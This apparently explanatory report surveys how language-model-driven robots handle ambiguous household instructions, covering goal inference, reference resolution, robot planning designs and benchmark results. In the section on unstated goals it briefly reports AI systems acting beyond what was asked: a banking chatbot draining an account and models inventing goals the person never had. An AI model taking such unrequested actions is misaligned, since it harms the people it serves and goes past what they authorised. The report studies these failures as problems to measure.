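# Ambiguous instructions to robots driven by language models: which task, which objects, and how to act

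## How an instruction becomes movement, and where it can be read in several ways

A robot driven by a language model takes instructions in everyday speech, where older robots needed a control panel or a new program for each job. It uses a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text, or a related model that also takes in camera images. The model turns a request into something the motors can carry out. People leave a lot unsaid when they talk to machines, as they do with each other, so their requests are often ambiguous, meaning that they fit several different things the robot could do. This problem has begun to matter outside laboratories. In September 2026 the company Figure said that its humanoid robot had tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes it had never entered before, with a 56% success rate on whole tasks, according to Gulf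 News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*. No independent reviewers have checked the company's figures.

Suppose someone says "help me with the dishes" to a robot in a kitchen with three dirty plates and a dirty cast-iron pan in the sink, two wet glasses on the rack and an empty dishwasher. This example and its numbers are invented. An *interpretation* is one complete reading of the request, written as a triple (g, S, θ). The goal g is the task: washing, drying, loading the dishwasher or putting away. S is the set of objects the robot will handle. The parameters θ are the other details the motors need, such as the slot for each plate, the pressure on the sponge and the speed of the arm. A request can leave any part of the triple unspecified, which gives three kinds of ambiguity: goal, object-reference and action-parameter.

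Six objects have 2⁶ − 1 = 63 non-empty subsets, so four goals give 4 × 63 = 252 readings without counting the parameters θ. With θ included, the number of readings is infinite, because speeds and forces vary continuously. Even without θ, 252 is too low because it assumes one goal for everything the robot touches. A thoughtful guest might load the plates, scrub the pan by hand and dry the glasses, which is a sequence of three triples. If each object can have its own goal or stay where it is, there are 5⁶ − 1 = 15,624 possibilities.

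Common sense rules out nearly all of the 252 readings. Washing and loading make sense only for the four dirty objects, which have 15 non-empty subsets, and drying and putting away make sense only for the two glasses, which have three. That leaves 15 + 15 + 3 + 3 = 36 readings. People rarely mean one plate out of three, so the plates can count as one item and the glasses as another, which reduces the 36 to eight. Cast iron rusts in a dishwasher, which rules out the two readings that involve loading the pan. The remaining six are to wash the plates, wash the pan, wash both, load the plates, dry the glasses, or put the glasses away.

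A robot can't rank the six remaining readings from general knowledge about kitchens, because the right one depends on this person and this moment. "Help me" probably means drying if she is already standing at the sink with a sponge, but probably not if she is on her way out of the door. Ruling out the other readings also required facts that the instruction doesn't contain, so a robot that mistakes the cast-iron pan for a steel one will keep a reading it should have dropped.

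### From words to motion

Before about 2021, language models played a supporting role in robotics. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026) describes early systems in which a model interpreted the words or the picture while a separate, hand-engineered controller determined what the robot did. Three later designs gave the model more of the work. Motors can follow only one trajectory at a time, so each design has to settle g, S and θ at some point. The designs differ in where this happens and whether anyone can see it.

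**An LLM planner** turns the instruction into a sequence of ready-made skills. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built an early one, SayCan, for a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen. The researchers defined 551 skills, each with a short label such as "pick up the sponge". At every step SayCan computes two numbers for each available skill. The LLM supplies the probability that the label is a sensible next step for the instruction. A second model, which has learned from the robot's attempts in simulation, supplies the probability that the robot would succeed at that skill from where it now stands. SayCan multiplies the two:

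$$p(\text{useful next step} \mid \text{instruction}) \times p(\text{success} \mid \text{current scene})$$

The robot carries out the skill with the highest product, and the system adds that skill's label to the plan. The calculation then repeats until "done" has the highest product. The second factor provides the *grounding*, which links words to particular things, places and actions around the robot.

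Each label names an action and an object, so SayCan determines the goal g and the objects S one label at a time. The list of labels is the only record of the overall goal. A trained lower-level controller determines θ, how to act, and it receives the label and the camera image but not the original request.

When two readings have similar probabilities, multiplying each by the robot's success rate can decide between them for a reason unrelated to what the person wanted. Suppose the LLM gives "pick up the plate" 0.30 and "pick up the glass" 0.28, and the robot succeeds with plates 70% of the time and with glasses 90%. The products are 0.21 and 0.25, so the robot chooses the glass because glasses are easier to hold.

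Ahn and colleagues tried SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. Its plans were right 84% of the time, and the robot carried them through 74% of the time; in a real kitchen the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the success estimates, planning fell to 67%. SayCan correctly planned all 15 requests with an abstract verb ("restock the rice chips on the far counter"), but only 67% of the 15 with an abstract noun ("bring me a fruit"). Ahn and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of nouns, since there were 15 objects and five locations but only six verbs. So in that kitchen S caused more errors than g, though six verbs leave little room for misunderstanding the task. They also report trouble with ambiguous references, such as requests for drinks with caffeine. The raters accepted any plan that could achieve the instruction as worded, so the 84% doesn't measure how often the robot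 found the reading that the speaker had in mind.

**Generated robot code** replaces the list of skills with a program. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, gave a language model the names of the robot's perception and movement functions, together with a few sample requests and the code for each. A new request goes in as a comment, the model continues with Python, and the robot runs it. For the kitchen the result might look like this (an invented example):

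```
# help me with the dishes.
items = parse_obj('the dirty dishes')
for item in items:
    pick_up(item, force=10)
    place_in(item, 'dishwasher', speed=0.2)
```

The functions in the loop determine the task g, which is loading the dishwasher. The call to `parse_obj` determines the objects S. In Liang and colleagues' system, that function is a small program written by the language model. It matches a description to names on a list of detected objects, so that "sea-colored block" becomes "blue block". The numbers determine θ, how the robot acts. In their examples, moving a block "toward the right" adds 0.3 to its position, "a bit to the right" adds 0.1, or ten centimetres, and "faster" doubles a speed from 0.1 to 0.2.

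A programmer can inspect all of this, which is an advantage over a trained controller. They could quickly see that "the dishes" has become "the dirty dishes" and that the glasses are missing. But the program contains only one of the six readings, with no record of the other five. Liang and colleagues did check each program for import statements and a few risky Python commands before running it, which protects the computer but not the pan.

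The available functions also limit which readings of an instruction a robot can carry out. *CaP-X* (2026), a test of 12 newer models on robot programming, found that success rose when people supplied well-crafted high-level functions and fell as the researchers took them away. If nobody has written a function for drying and the model cannot build one from simpler motions, the robot cannot dry the glasses, even if that is what the person asked for.

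More recent systems have changed when these choices are made. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had one model write robot tools in advance. Another model picked a tool and its settings from the camera view, ran one complete motion, looked at the result and picked again. On five simulated tasks, two models working this way succeeded in 56% of episodes, compared with 24% when the same models wrote a whole program in advance with the same tools. There were only 25 episodes for each model and method, and the tasks had definite goals, so the results don't directly show how either method handles ambiguous requests. The timing is still relevant to such requests, because choosing after each motion leaves room to change course, while a program written in advance contains every later choice of object and amount, or at least the rule for making it, before the robot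 has touched anything.

**A vision-language-action model (VLA)** maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot movements, without a skill list or a program. Engineers train it largely by imitation. People demonstrate tasks, and training adjusts the network until it gives high probability to the demonstrators' actions, given the images and the instruction. In the simplest version, a single calculation determines g, S and θ together and outputs only motion, with no intermediate step that anyone can read.

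Some VLAs add such a step. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi_{0.5}$*, describe a model that first writes a short subtask and then computes a brief burst of movement for it. For "put away the dishes" the subtask might be "pick up the plate". With o for what the cameras and joint sensors register, ℓ for the person's instruction, ℓ̂ for the subtask and a for the movements, the model factors as

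$$p(a, \hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell) = p(a \mid o, \hat{\ell}) \; p(\hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell)$$

The last factor picks the next action and names an object, which covers the current piece of g and much of S. The factor before it supplies θ but does not contain ℓ, so the movements depend on the subtask alone. If someone says "put away the dishes, gently" and the subtask comes out as "pick up the plate", the word "gently" has no effect on how the arm moves. Whether trained models tend to lose words this way has to be measured.

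Companies now combine the designs. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu present a Google model that talks with people, plans the steps of a task, and hands the motor work to a VLA. In the previous generation, the planner passed each step to the VLA as an instruction in ordinary language (Google DeepMind, 2025). The robot can therefore misread a request at two points. The planner may choose the wrong task, and its instruction to the VLA may be ambiguous, as "pick up the plate" is when there are three plates.

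By contrast, *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) removes the VLA. Its humanoid worked in an unfamiliar kitchen, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra calling a small library of motor skills directly. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf*, the model determines only what should happen and where, while a laptop computes how the arm moves. The split is nearly clean, with the language model determining g, S and the places, and the rest of θ determined outside it.

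The step at which an instruction's interpretation becomes fixed can vary from run to run. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let coding agents (language models that write and run software on their own) choose how to control simulated robots. The agents steered the robot move by move in 61% of the sampled attempts when the simulation paused for them, but wrote a program in 97% when it kept running.

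### Ambiguity, vagueness, underspecification, uncertainty

Robotics researchers use the words "ambiguity" and "uncertainty" loosely. Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, complain that some studies treat the two as the same thing, and that many others call any lack of information "ambiguity". They start from dictionary definitions and work through examples of orders to a household robot.

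Sun and colleagues call an expression *ambiguous* when it has two or more distinct interpretations. "Pick up the apple on the table" is ambiguous when several apples lie there. *Vagueness* means that a concept has no sharp boundary. "Clean this table thoroughly" is vague because there is no exact point at which cleaning becomes thorough. *Uncertainty* is incomplete knowledge. "Pick up the toy car from under the table" may be a clear instruction, but if the car is out of view, the robot lacks the information to confirm that it is there. Sun and colleagues separate uncertainty that more information would remove from uncertainty due to chance events, such as people walking across the robot's path. One instruction can raise several of these problems at once. In a room with several tables, "move closer to the table" doesn't specify which table or how close.

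The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. The robot can settle the question of the toy car by looking under the table, but looking at the apples again would only confirm that there are several. The question "which apple?" has a short list of possible answers, while "how thoroughly?" does not.

This scheme has no category for *underspecification*, and instructions to robots need one. An instruction is underspecified when it leaves out information that the robot needs in order to act as the person wants. "Put the glasses away" doesn't name a shelf. Even if none of its words is ambiguous or vague, the robot can't finish the job without choosing one. Sun and colleagues class "deliver this glass to another room", in a home with many rooms, as ambiguous, but it is arguably underspecified. "Another room" has a single meaning and leaves the choice of room open, perhaps because the speaker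 doesn't care which one the robot picks.

This report therefore uses "action-parameter ambiguity" more broadly than Sun and colleagues would accept, to include what they call vagueness as well as missing amounts and places. It groups these together because the robot needs values for θ whether the instruction is vague, as with "gently", or leaves out information, such as which shelf to use.

### The sentence and the scene

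A sentence is rarely ambiguous by itself. For example, "Bring me the cup" is clear in a room with one cup but ambiguous in a room with three. Some ambiguity does come from the language itself, when a word has two senses or a phrase has two possible structures. Sun and colleagues count both this kind and ambiguity that arises only when the words are applied to the surroundings, as with the apples.

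Lindes and Skiker (2025), in *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World*, note that a category name such as "the microwave" is usually enough to identify an object in a simple scene where every object is of a different kind. In kitchens and bedrooms, which have many drawers and cups, it often isn't, so people refer to colour, position or use, as in "the drawer next to the fridge" or "the silverware drawer". What a verb requires can also depend on its object. Cooking a potato, cooking scrambled eggs and cooking dinner are very different tasks, and a robot cannot determine what "cook" requires until it has identified what is to be cooked.

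The same is true of the invented kitchen. Without the dishwasher, the 252 readings drop to 3 × 63 = 189. If the dishwasher stays but the sink is cleared, only the two glasses remain and there are 4 × 3 = 12 readings. If the dishwasher is full of clean plates, unloading it becomes a possible goal, and may well be the most likely one. The request is "help me with the dishes" in every case, so a robot can't use a list of ambiguous phrases to recognize an ambiguous instruction. It has to compare the words with what is in front of it, and if its cameras miss an object, an ambiguous request can look clear.

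### What a body adds

A user can ask a chatbot again after a wrong answer, but a robot that misreads a request may already have moved something. Ahn and colleagues noted that language models may interpret an instruction in a way that is nonsensical or unsafe in a particular setting, because they learn without observing how their words affect any physical process. Having the model write program code does not remove the difficulty. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) points out that code is discrete and symbolic, while physical action is continuous, partly random and subject to limits of contact and safety.

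Many physical actions can't be undone. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 28% of the time on 391 hard tasks under conditions like those of a real robot, with only sensor readings and, on most tasks, no second start. The rate rose to 45% with exact knowledge of where every object was and to 53% with unlimited resets, so being able to start over helped more than knowing the objects' positions. The instructions spelled out every convention that the model could not infer, so most of the failures were in execution rather than understanding. But a robot that acts on a misunderstood instruction often can't undo the result either.

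Some wrong readings do much more harm than others. If the robot dries the glasses when the person wanted the plates washed, she loses a few minutes. If it loads the cast-iron pan with the plates, the pan rusts. If it grips a glass too hard, the glass breaks and leaves shards in the sink where she is about to put her hands. In one demonstration, Huh and colleagues asked their humanoid to throw away the milk and juice cartons that had "gone bad". In another, someone told it, "I forgot my medicine, can you get it for me?" The robot searched its stored images, found the right drawer and handed over the tablets. If the drawer had held two kinds of tablets, a wrong guess about S could have made someone ill.

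## Which task is meant: goal ambiguity

The six plausible readings of "help me with the dishes" involve four different tasks, so the request has goal ambiguity. If a robot chooses the wrong task, it can fail to help even when it does everything else perfectly.

### Where goal ambiguity comes from

Some verbs hardly name a task. Someone who says "deal with the pan" or "handle the dishes" makes clear that something needs doing, but not what. "Clean up" is a little more specific because it describes how things should look at the end, but it doesn't give the steps. Lindes and Skiker point out that it may involve identifying a mess, fetching cleaning tools and wiping a surface.

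Like "cook", other verbs change meaning with their object. Lindes and Skiker also give the example of "discard", which can mean putting something in the bin, in the recycling or down the sink. "Discard the milk" is clear enough if the robot can tell milk from an empty carton. A robot that mistakes the milk for an empty carton will also get the task wrong and put the milk in the recycling.

People also state needs instead of tasks. If someone says "I'm thirsty," the robot has to work out what would meet the need, and there are usually several possibilities. The speaker might want a glass of water, a cup of tea or the bottle she left in the next room. She might also want nothing from the robot, so a robot that treats every such remark as an instruction will sometimes act when no one wants it to.

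A request can also be for help with a job already under way. Someone washing plates who asks "can you help?" has usually divided the job in her head and wants the robot to do the part she isn't doing, so the most visible task, washing, is a poor guess.

### Combining words and actions

*Goal inference* means estimating what someone wants from what she says and does. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, gives a way to do it:

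$$P(g \mid \text{words}, \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{words} \mid g)\; P(\text{actions} \mid g)\; P(g)$$

P(g) is the *prior*, the probability of a goal before the robot takes this person's words and actions into account. P(words | g) is the probability that someone who wanted g would say what this person said, and P(actions | g) is the probability that someone who wanted g would act as this person did. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The robot multiplies the three numbers for each candidate goal, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the probabilities add up to one.

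Suppose the person in the kitchen is washing plates. She says "help me with the dishes" and holds out a wet one. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Task for the robot | Prior | Words | Actions | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wash | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 10% |
| Dry | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.030 | 75% |
| Load the dishwasher | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 7.5% |
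| Put away | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.003 | 7.5% |
| Total | 1.00 | | | 0.040 | 100% |

Her words barely help to identify the task, because she might say them whichever task she wanted. Without the "actions" column, washing would be the most probable task at 42%, followed by loading (32%), drying (21%) and putting away (5%). But she is 15 times as likely to hold out a wet plate when she wants it dried as when she wants the robot to wash (0.75 against 0.05). The gesture therefore raises drying from half as probable as washing to seven and a half times as probable.

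The formula multiplies the two columns, which treats words and actions as independent once the goal is known, but they often aren't. If she says "take this" while holding out the plate, the phrase and the gesture are nearly the same evidence, and the formula counts it twice.

### Tests with a hidden goal

*HandMeThat* (Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2023) is an early test of requests that make sense only if you know the person's goal. It runs in a text simulation of a home with 14 locations and usually more than 200 movable objects. The robot reads a log of what a simulated woman has done so far, but it isn't told her goal, such as bottling fruit. In one example, she takes fruit out of the fridge, puts it on the counter, and asks, "can you hand me that one on the table please?" She wants the knife, because she is about to slice the fruit.

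The wording comes from a model of a speaker who balances clarity against effort. The speaker tends to leave out what a listener who knew her goal could fill in. Wan and colleagues sorted the episodes into four levels of difficulty. The table gives success rates on the second version of the test, when the robot could see every object.

| Level | What the robot needs | People | Simple rule | Trained network |
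|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The words alone | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| 2 | The words and the woman's goal | 80% | 64% | 29% |
| 3 | Both, and reasoning about why she chose those words | 40% | 39% | 13% |
| 4 | Information missing from the episode | 30% | 29% | 15% |

The network learned from demonstrations and is far smaller than today's language models, so its scores don't show what a current robot could do. Telling it the woman's goal gave a more useful result. Its success rate rose from 13% to 24% on level 3 but fell slightly on level 1, where the goal doesn't matter. This is good evidence that knowing the goal helps with ambiguous requests in particular.

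The simple rule guesses that the woman wants another object of the kind she has just been handling. It had an advantage over the network because it received the request in a clean logical form. Even so, it comes strikingly close to matching people on levels 3 and 4. In the first version it scored only 28% on level 2, while people scored 80%. Some of those early episodes were impossible to solve. For example, a robot that had watched the woman pack fruit for a picnic couldn't tell whether she wanted milk or juice next. For the second version, Wan and colleagues therefore used fewer goals, kept only "bring me" requests, and interrupted the woman at points where her earlier actions would indicate what she needed.

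The changes made the test fairer, but they also made "more of the same" a good strategy. That strategy fails in the kitchen, where a woman washing plates needs someone to dry them. Since every request in the second version is "bring me", the robot always knows its own task. It uses the person's goal to work out which object she means, not to choose between tasks such as washing and drying.

Tan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, came closer to that choice with a system called CLIPS, which applies Bayes' rule directly. CLIPS assumes that the person has planned the job for both parties, does her own share and says part of the plan aloud. It works in three steps:

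1. For every possible goal, a planning program estimates how much effort each action by the person or the robot would lead to. If the person's actions would be efficient for a goal, they count in its favour.
2. CLIPS turns parts of each plan into short commands, such as "hand over key 2, which is blue". A language model then estimates how likely someone with that command in mind would be to use the person's exact words.
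3. CLIPS combines these probabilities with the prior, which is equal for all goals.

So the language model supplies only P(words | g) and never chooses the goal. A programmer can inspect the rest of the calculation.

CLIPS also leaves the robot's own behaviour out of the evidence about the person's goal. Otherwise, a robot meant to help that has stood still so far would treat its stillness as part of her plan, favour goals for which she needs no help, and so keep standing still.

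Tan and colleagues wrote 30 problems for a grid puzzle in which a person wants one of four gems behind locked doors, and 25 for a simulated household. In one household problem, a person puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The assistant has to infer that she wants three of each. In the puzzle, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74 when it used both words and actions, 0.55 when it used only the words, and 0.31 when it used only the actions. In the household, the figures were 0.63, 0.37 and 0.25. A perfect score was impossible because some problems didn't contain enough information to tell the goals apart. A hundred people who tried the puzzles averaged 0.67.

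GPT-4V, an early vision-language model, scored 0.29 on the puzzles. Its score is now of little use as a comparison, because the model is several generations old and saw only a picture of the final moment. The comparison between words, actions and both together remains more useful because all three used the same method.

CLIPS can also help when the goal is uncertain, by choosing the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals that are still possible. When the person asked it to unlock a red door and there were two, it chose the one that led to both of the gems she might have wanted. Similarly, in the kitchen example, drying the plate is the right first step under two of the four goals, because a plate has to be dry before anyone puts it away. Those two goals have a combined probability of 82.5%. Whether that is high enough to act without asking depends on how serious a mistake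 would be, which a later section discusses.

These results warrant caution because the simulated person in the helpfulness trials made joint plans of just the kind that CLIPS assumes, and real people are less orderly. CLIPS also had a complete list of possible goals, all equally probable at the start.

### Needs and unstated goals

In HandMeThat and CLIPS, the person asks for something. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions*, tested statements that only express a need, such as "I'm thirsty" and "I want to crack walnuts". In their system, AIDE, GPT-5 names a tool that would meet the need, and image-recognition models find the tool and mark where to hold it and which part performs the task. AIDE also stores earlier needs and the tools that met them, and it can search these records quickly enough for the robot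 to update its plan about ten times a second as it moves. If the tool is out of sight, AIDE picks a likely place to look, such as the fridge for a cold drink.

AIDE produced a correct plan 83% of the time on 200 pairs of instructions and generated pictures, and 88% of the time on 200 pairs with real pictures. The best of eight other methods reached 49% and 54%, and GPT-5 alone reached 29.5% and 33.5%. These gaps overstate the difference in understanding what the person wanted, because a correct plan also had to identify the tool's handle and working part. On choosing the tool alone, AIDE scored 94.5% and 95%, the best of the other methods scored 82% and 88%, and GPT-5 by itself scored 50.5% and 78%. Most of AIDE's lead over the best of the other methods therefore comes from identifying the parts of the tool.

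GPT-5 also wrote both the stored instructions and the separate test instructions, so needs stated in people's own words may be harder to interpret. Most of the needs also make the goal clear. If someone wants to crack walnuts, the only open question is whether to use a hammer or a heavy book. "I'm thirsty" leaves more open. In the trial with a real robot, AIDE responded to it by grasping a cup, which is a sensible first step but doesn't give the person a drink.

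People may also state one goal and leave out others because they assume the machine will meet those too. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, give the example of someone who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. She expects, without saying so, that it will schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. Instead, it immediately uses all the money in her current account, and she runs up overdraft fees.

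To test whether language models detect such omissions, Sikes and Sreedharan generated 500 problems in five standard planning domains, including stacking blocks and delivering packages. Each problem had a complete goal of two to six facts, such as "block 5 is on block 1", and the researchers removed at least one fact from the robot's copy. A model received the incomplete goal, the true starting situation, what the person believed that situation to be, and the plan she expected the robot to follow. It had to infer the complete goal. The plan provides clues because people don't usually plan steps that serve no purpose.

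The strongest model, Qwen3.5-27B, named the complete goal with nothing added in 12% to 52% of problems, depending on the domain. Gemma-4-26B did so in 4% to 31%. None of the models responded with a question, but this counts less against them because the prompt told them to name the goal.

In a second experiment, Sikes and Sreedharan told the models to ask questions first. Another language model, which knew the complete goal, answered them in the person's place. Gemma's success rate on the block problems rose from 13% to 42% with one prompt and from 11% to 47% with another. But Qwen's success rate on problems about planetary rovers fell from 52% to 37%, and over all the domains the best prompt was still one without questions. One likely reason is that the models more often added goals that the person didn't have, like a kitchen robot that learns that someone wants the plates dried and also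 rearranges the cupboard. Qwen added such goals in 11% of its answers before the questions and 36% afterwards.

The simulated person was also unreliable. It sometimes stated the complete goal, which made the problem trivial, and sometimes gave false information. The models were of moderate size and the problems were abstract, so the percentages can't be applied to household robots. The finding that an answer helps only if the model can use it without inventing further wishes probably does apply to them.

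### When goal inference fails

Bayes' rule guarantees that the arithmetic is consistent, but the result is only as accurate as the inputs. The prior is the easiest to get wrong, because it differs between households. Suppose nobody in this home dries dishes by hand, so the right prior is 0.02 for drying instead of 0.20, and 0.48 for loading instead of 0.30. With the other numbers unchanged, the probability of drying falls from 75% to 20%, and loading becomes the most likely task at only 32%, so the gesture no longer makes clear which task is meant.

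The meaning of the gesture can also vary between homes. If this family always rinses plates before loading them, she might well hold out a wet plate when she wants it in the dishwasher. Raising the probability that she would do so from 0.05 to 0.60 brings the probability that she wants the plate loaded to 85%. A robot using averages across homes would be confidently wrong, and it would repeat the mistake every evening until it learned the family's habits.

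A language model can't supply those habits from general knowledge. In August 2025 Lindes and Skiker gave ChatGPT a list of 84 objects in a kitchen and asked where to store a dozen things. It gave sensible general answers, such as drawers for the cutlery, but listed all nine drawers without saying which one. It also chose the fridge for the potatoes and classified a house plant as perishable food. Lindes and Skiker attribute some of this to their own prompt, which offered only six types of object and didn't describe what belonged where. They propose that the robot remember where it has found things before, and ask or accept correction when it doesn't know.

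Leaving the true goal off the list causes a different kind of error. Suppose the plate is chipped and the person is holding it over the bin because she wants the robot to throw it away. None of the four tasks explains this well. Say the probability of her action is 0.01 if she wants the plate dried and 0.001 for each of the other tasks. The products add up to 0.00055, and drying accounts for 0.0004 of that, or 73%. This is almost the same answer as before, although drying now explains her action much less well. Dividing by the total hides the problem because it makes the probabilities of the listed tasks add up to 1, however poorly they explain what she did.

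The total is more informative. It was 0.040 when she held out a wet plate to dry and is now about 73 times smaller, which suggests that something is missing from the list. A robot that uses only the percentages would miss this warning. The warning is rough, though, because any unusual or very detailed observation also makes the total small.

Most earlier methods for inferring goals from actions choose from a fixed list. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to write the list and revise it after each action. If someone says "I want a quick Italian dinner" and puts water on to boil, the candidates might be pasta and rice dishes. When they add pasta to the pot, the model removes the rice dishes and keeps pasta with several possible sauces. In cooking tasks, mostly simulated,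 Ghose and colleagues report that using words and actions together gave steadier predictions and fewer mistakes than using either alone. An open-ended list is less likely to omit the true goal, but the language model may still fail to generate it. The model also scores how well each goal fits, using its own judgement rather than an explicit account of how people plan.

All of these methods need to know what the person has been doing. Ghose and colleagues assume that the robot sees every action, which is reasonable in a test where person and robot take turns but not in a home. If the robot comes in from the hall just after she has put down the sponge, it can use only her words. Its best guess is then washing, at 42%, the part of the job she was doing herself. The results for CLIPS suggest how much the missing information matters. In the simulated household, the probability of the true goal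 fell from 0.63 to 0.37 when the person's actions were left out.

The robot also has to distinguish between seeing her do nothing and not seeing what she did. If she had been standing idle, that would be evidence that she wanted someone else to start on the washing. If the camera was pointing the other way, the robot has no such evidence and should leave the action term out. Some signs of what it missed may still be visible. Suds in the sink and one clean, wet plate next to two dirty ones suggest that someone has already started washing, and the robot can use those traces in place of the actions it didn't see.

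## Which objects are meant: reference ambiguity

Suppose the robot has inferred that the woman at the sink wants help with drying. She says "take the glass", but there are two wet glasses on the rack, and the instruction doesn't specify which one she means. This is object-reference ambiguity. Linguists call a phrase like "the glass" a *referring expression* and the thing the speaker means by it the *referent*.

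### Why a description fits several things

In the simplest case, the speaker uses a general name, such as "the cup", and several objects of that kind are present. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls this *instance ambiguity*. According to *CLUE* (2026), when a model matches words to parts of an image, this ambiguity spreads the match over all the competing objects instead of concentrating it on one.

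Adding an adjective doesn't always make clear which object is meant. "The comfortable couch" could mean either couch if people disagree about comfort, and "the large chair" depends on what counts as large. Ding and colleagues call this *attribute ambiguity*. "The largest chair" avoids it, as long as the robot has seen all the chairs.

*Spatial ambiguity* arises when the object meant depends on where someone is standing. If the robot faces the woman across a kitchen counter, the glass on her left is on its right. If it stands at a right angle to her, her left may be towards it or away from it. The robot needs to know where she is and which way she is facing. Even then, she may have described things from the robot's point of view to be helpful.

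Ding and colleagues also count "near" as spatial ambiguity, although the word is vague rather than dependent on viewpoint. They don't mention that one of their examples, "Move the chair near the table," is also grammatically ambiguous, because "near the table" can describe which chair to move or where to put it.

### Whether models notice

To test whether models recognize such cases, Ding and colleagues built Ambi3D, a collection of 22,081 instructions for 703 scanned rooms. A language model turned existing questions about the rooms into commands and wrote deliberately ambiguous ones. Experts added commands that only look ambiguous, such as one about "the chair by the window" in a room with several chairs. Three annotators, working separately, then judged each instruction while looking at the scan, and it stayed in the collection only if all three agreed on whether it was ambiguous.

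The annotators found 10,480 instructions clear and 11,601 ambiguous. Of the ambiguous ones, 5,333 had instance ambiguity, 2,216 attribute ambiguity and 1,750 spatial ambiguity. The other 2,302 had *action ambiguity*, in which the object is clear but the verb isn't, as in "handle the bicycle". Requiring all three annotators to agree makes the labels reliable, but it also removes the borderline cases, which a home robot would still face.

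Ding and colleagues asked ten existing models to classify the instructions without training on the task. Accuracy ranged from 47.7% to 64.2%. A program that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 52.5%, and six of the ten models did worse. Their own system, AmbiVer, reached 66.2%. The table shows AmbiVer and four of the ten models. Its last five columns give the percentage of each kind of instruction that each model classified correctly.

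| Model | Overall | Clear | Instance | Attribute | Spatial | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin3D | 48.5% | 94% | 7% | 10% | 5% | 8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 56.8% | 78% | 28% | 67% | 49% | 23% |
| LLaVA-Video | 57.9% | 21% | 90% | 97% | 88% | 92% |
| LLaVA-3D | 64.2% | 54% | 60% | 96% | 63% | 91% |
| AmbiVer | 66.2% | 68% | 54% | 88% | 78% | 59% |

Most of these models heavily favor one answer, either "clear" or "ambiguous". Robin3D, which works from 3D scans, labeled 94% of the clear instructions correctly but detected only 7% of the instance ambiguities. LLaVA-Video, which works from video frames, detected 90% of the instance ambiguities but labeled only 21% of the clear instructions correctly. A robot using Robin3D would act on almost any instruction, while one using LLaVA-Video would ask for clarification on about four out of five clear instructions.

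AmbiVer is more balanced, but it still missed nearly half of the instance ambiguities, slightly more than LLaVA-3D did. All five models did better on attribute ambiguity than on instance ambiguity, possibly because a word like "comfortable" is a clue in the text itself, whereas a model has to count the cups to detect that "the cup" is ambiguous.

Fine-tuning on Ambi3D instructions helped a great deal. The ten fine-tuned models scored between 76.9% and 82.8% on 54 rooms kept out of the training. AmbiVer scored 84.8% on the same rooms. Its lead is hard to interpret because Ding and colleagues describe fine-tuning only for the other models and don't explain why AmbiVer did so much better here than on the full collection.

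The researchers also tried the models, without fine-tuning, on 2,079 instructions for seven scenes from a different source. AmbiVer scored 71.5%, and the best other model scored 64.1%. Always answering "clear" would have scored 64.3%, since most of these instructions were clear.

The video models had only seven or eight billion parameters, and AmbiVer uses a model of the same size, so these results don't show how well the strongest available models do. Inadumi, Lee and Yoshino (2026) come closer to showing that in *Recognizing Dialogue Ambiguity via Candidate Set Visual Grounding*. They tested 18 models, including two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, on pictures with a short dialogue. The dialogue opens with an ambiguous request such as "Can you pass me the drink?", and each later exchange may narrow it down. After each exchange, the model has to draw a box around every object the request could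 still refer to.

When several objects fit, Inadumi and colleagues measure *precision*, the share of the model's boxes that are right, and *recall*, the share of the right objects that the model found. If four cups fit and the model marks two of them and a bowl, its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 1/2. The F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.57.

Both versions of GPT-5.6 scored 0.65, the best result, while pairs of human annotators agreed with each other at about 0.94. Larger models didn't reliably score higher. Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters was the best model when only one object fit, at 82%, but when several did it scored 0.44, lower than the 0.49 of the version with four billion parameters.

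Inadumi and colleagues reported precision and recall separately for some models, and these models had lower recall than precision. The objects they marked were mostly suitable, but they missed others. This is a serious weakness for a robot, because if it finds only one of two glasses, it has no reason to ask which one "take the glass" refers to. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra were not tested and may do better.

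### Counting objects, not pictures

A robot moving around a room can also make the opposite mistake. Its camera may record the same chair from 20 positions, and a program that counts the pictures will find 20 chairs. AmbiVer avoids this by combining the views before it judges the instruction:

1. A grammar program splits the instruction into an action, a target object, attributes and relations.
2. AmbiVer picks about 100 frames from a video of the room, keeping a new frame only when the camera has moved or turned far enough.
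3. An object detector draws a box around everything in each frame that matches the target.
4. For each box, AmbiVer computes a ray, a straight line from the camera through the box into the room. It links two boxes from different frames if their rays pass within 30 centimetres of each other, the angle between the rays is at most 60 degrees, and the smaller box has more than a fifth of the area of the larger.
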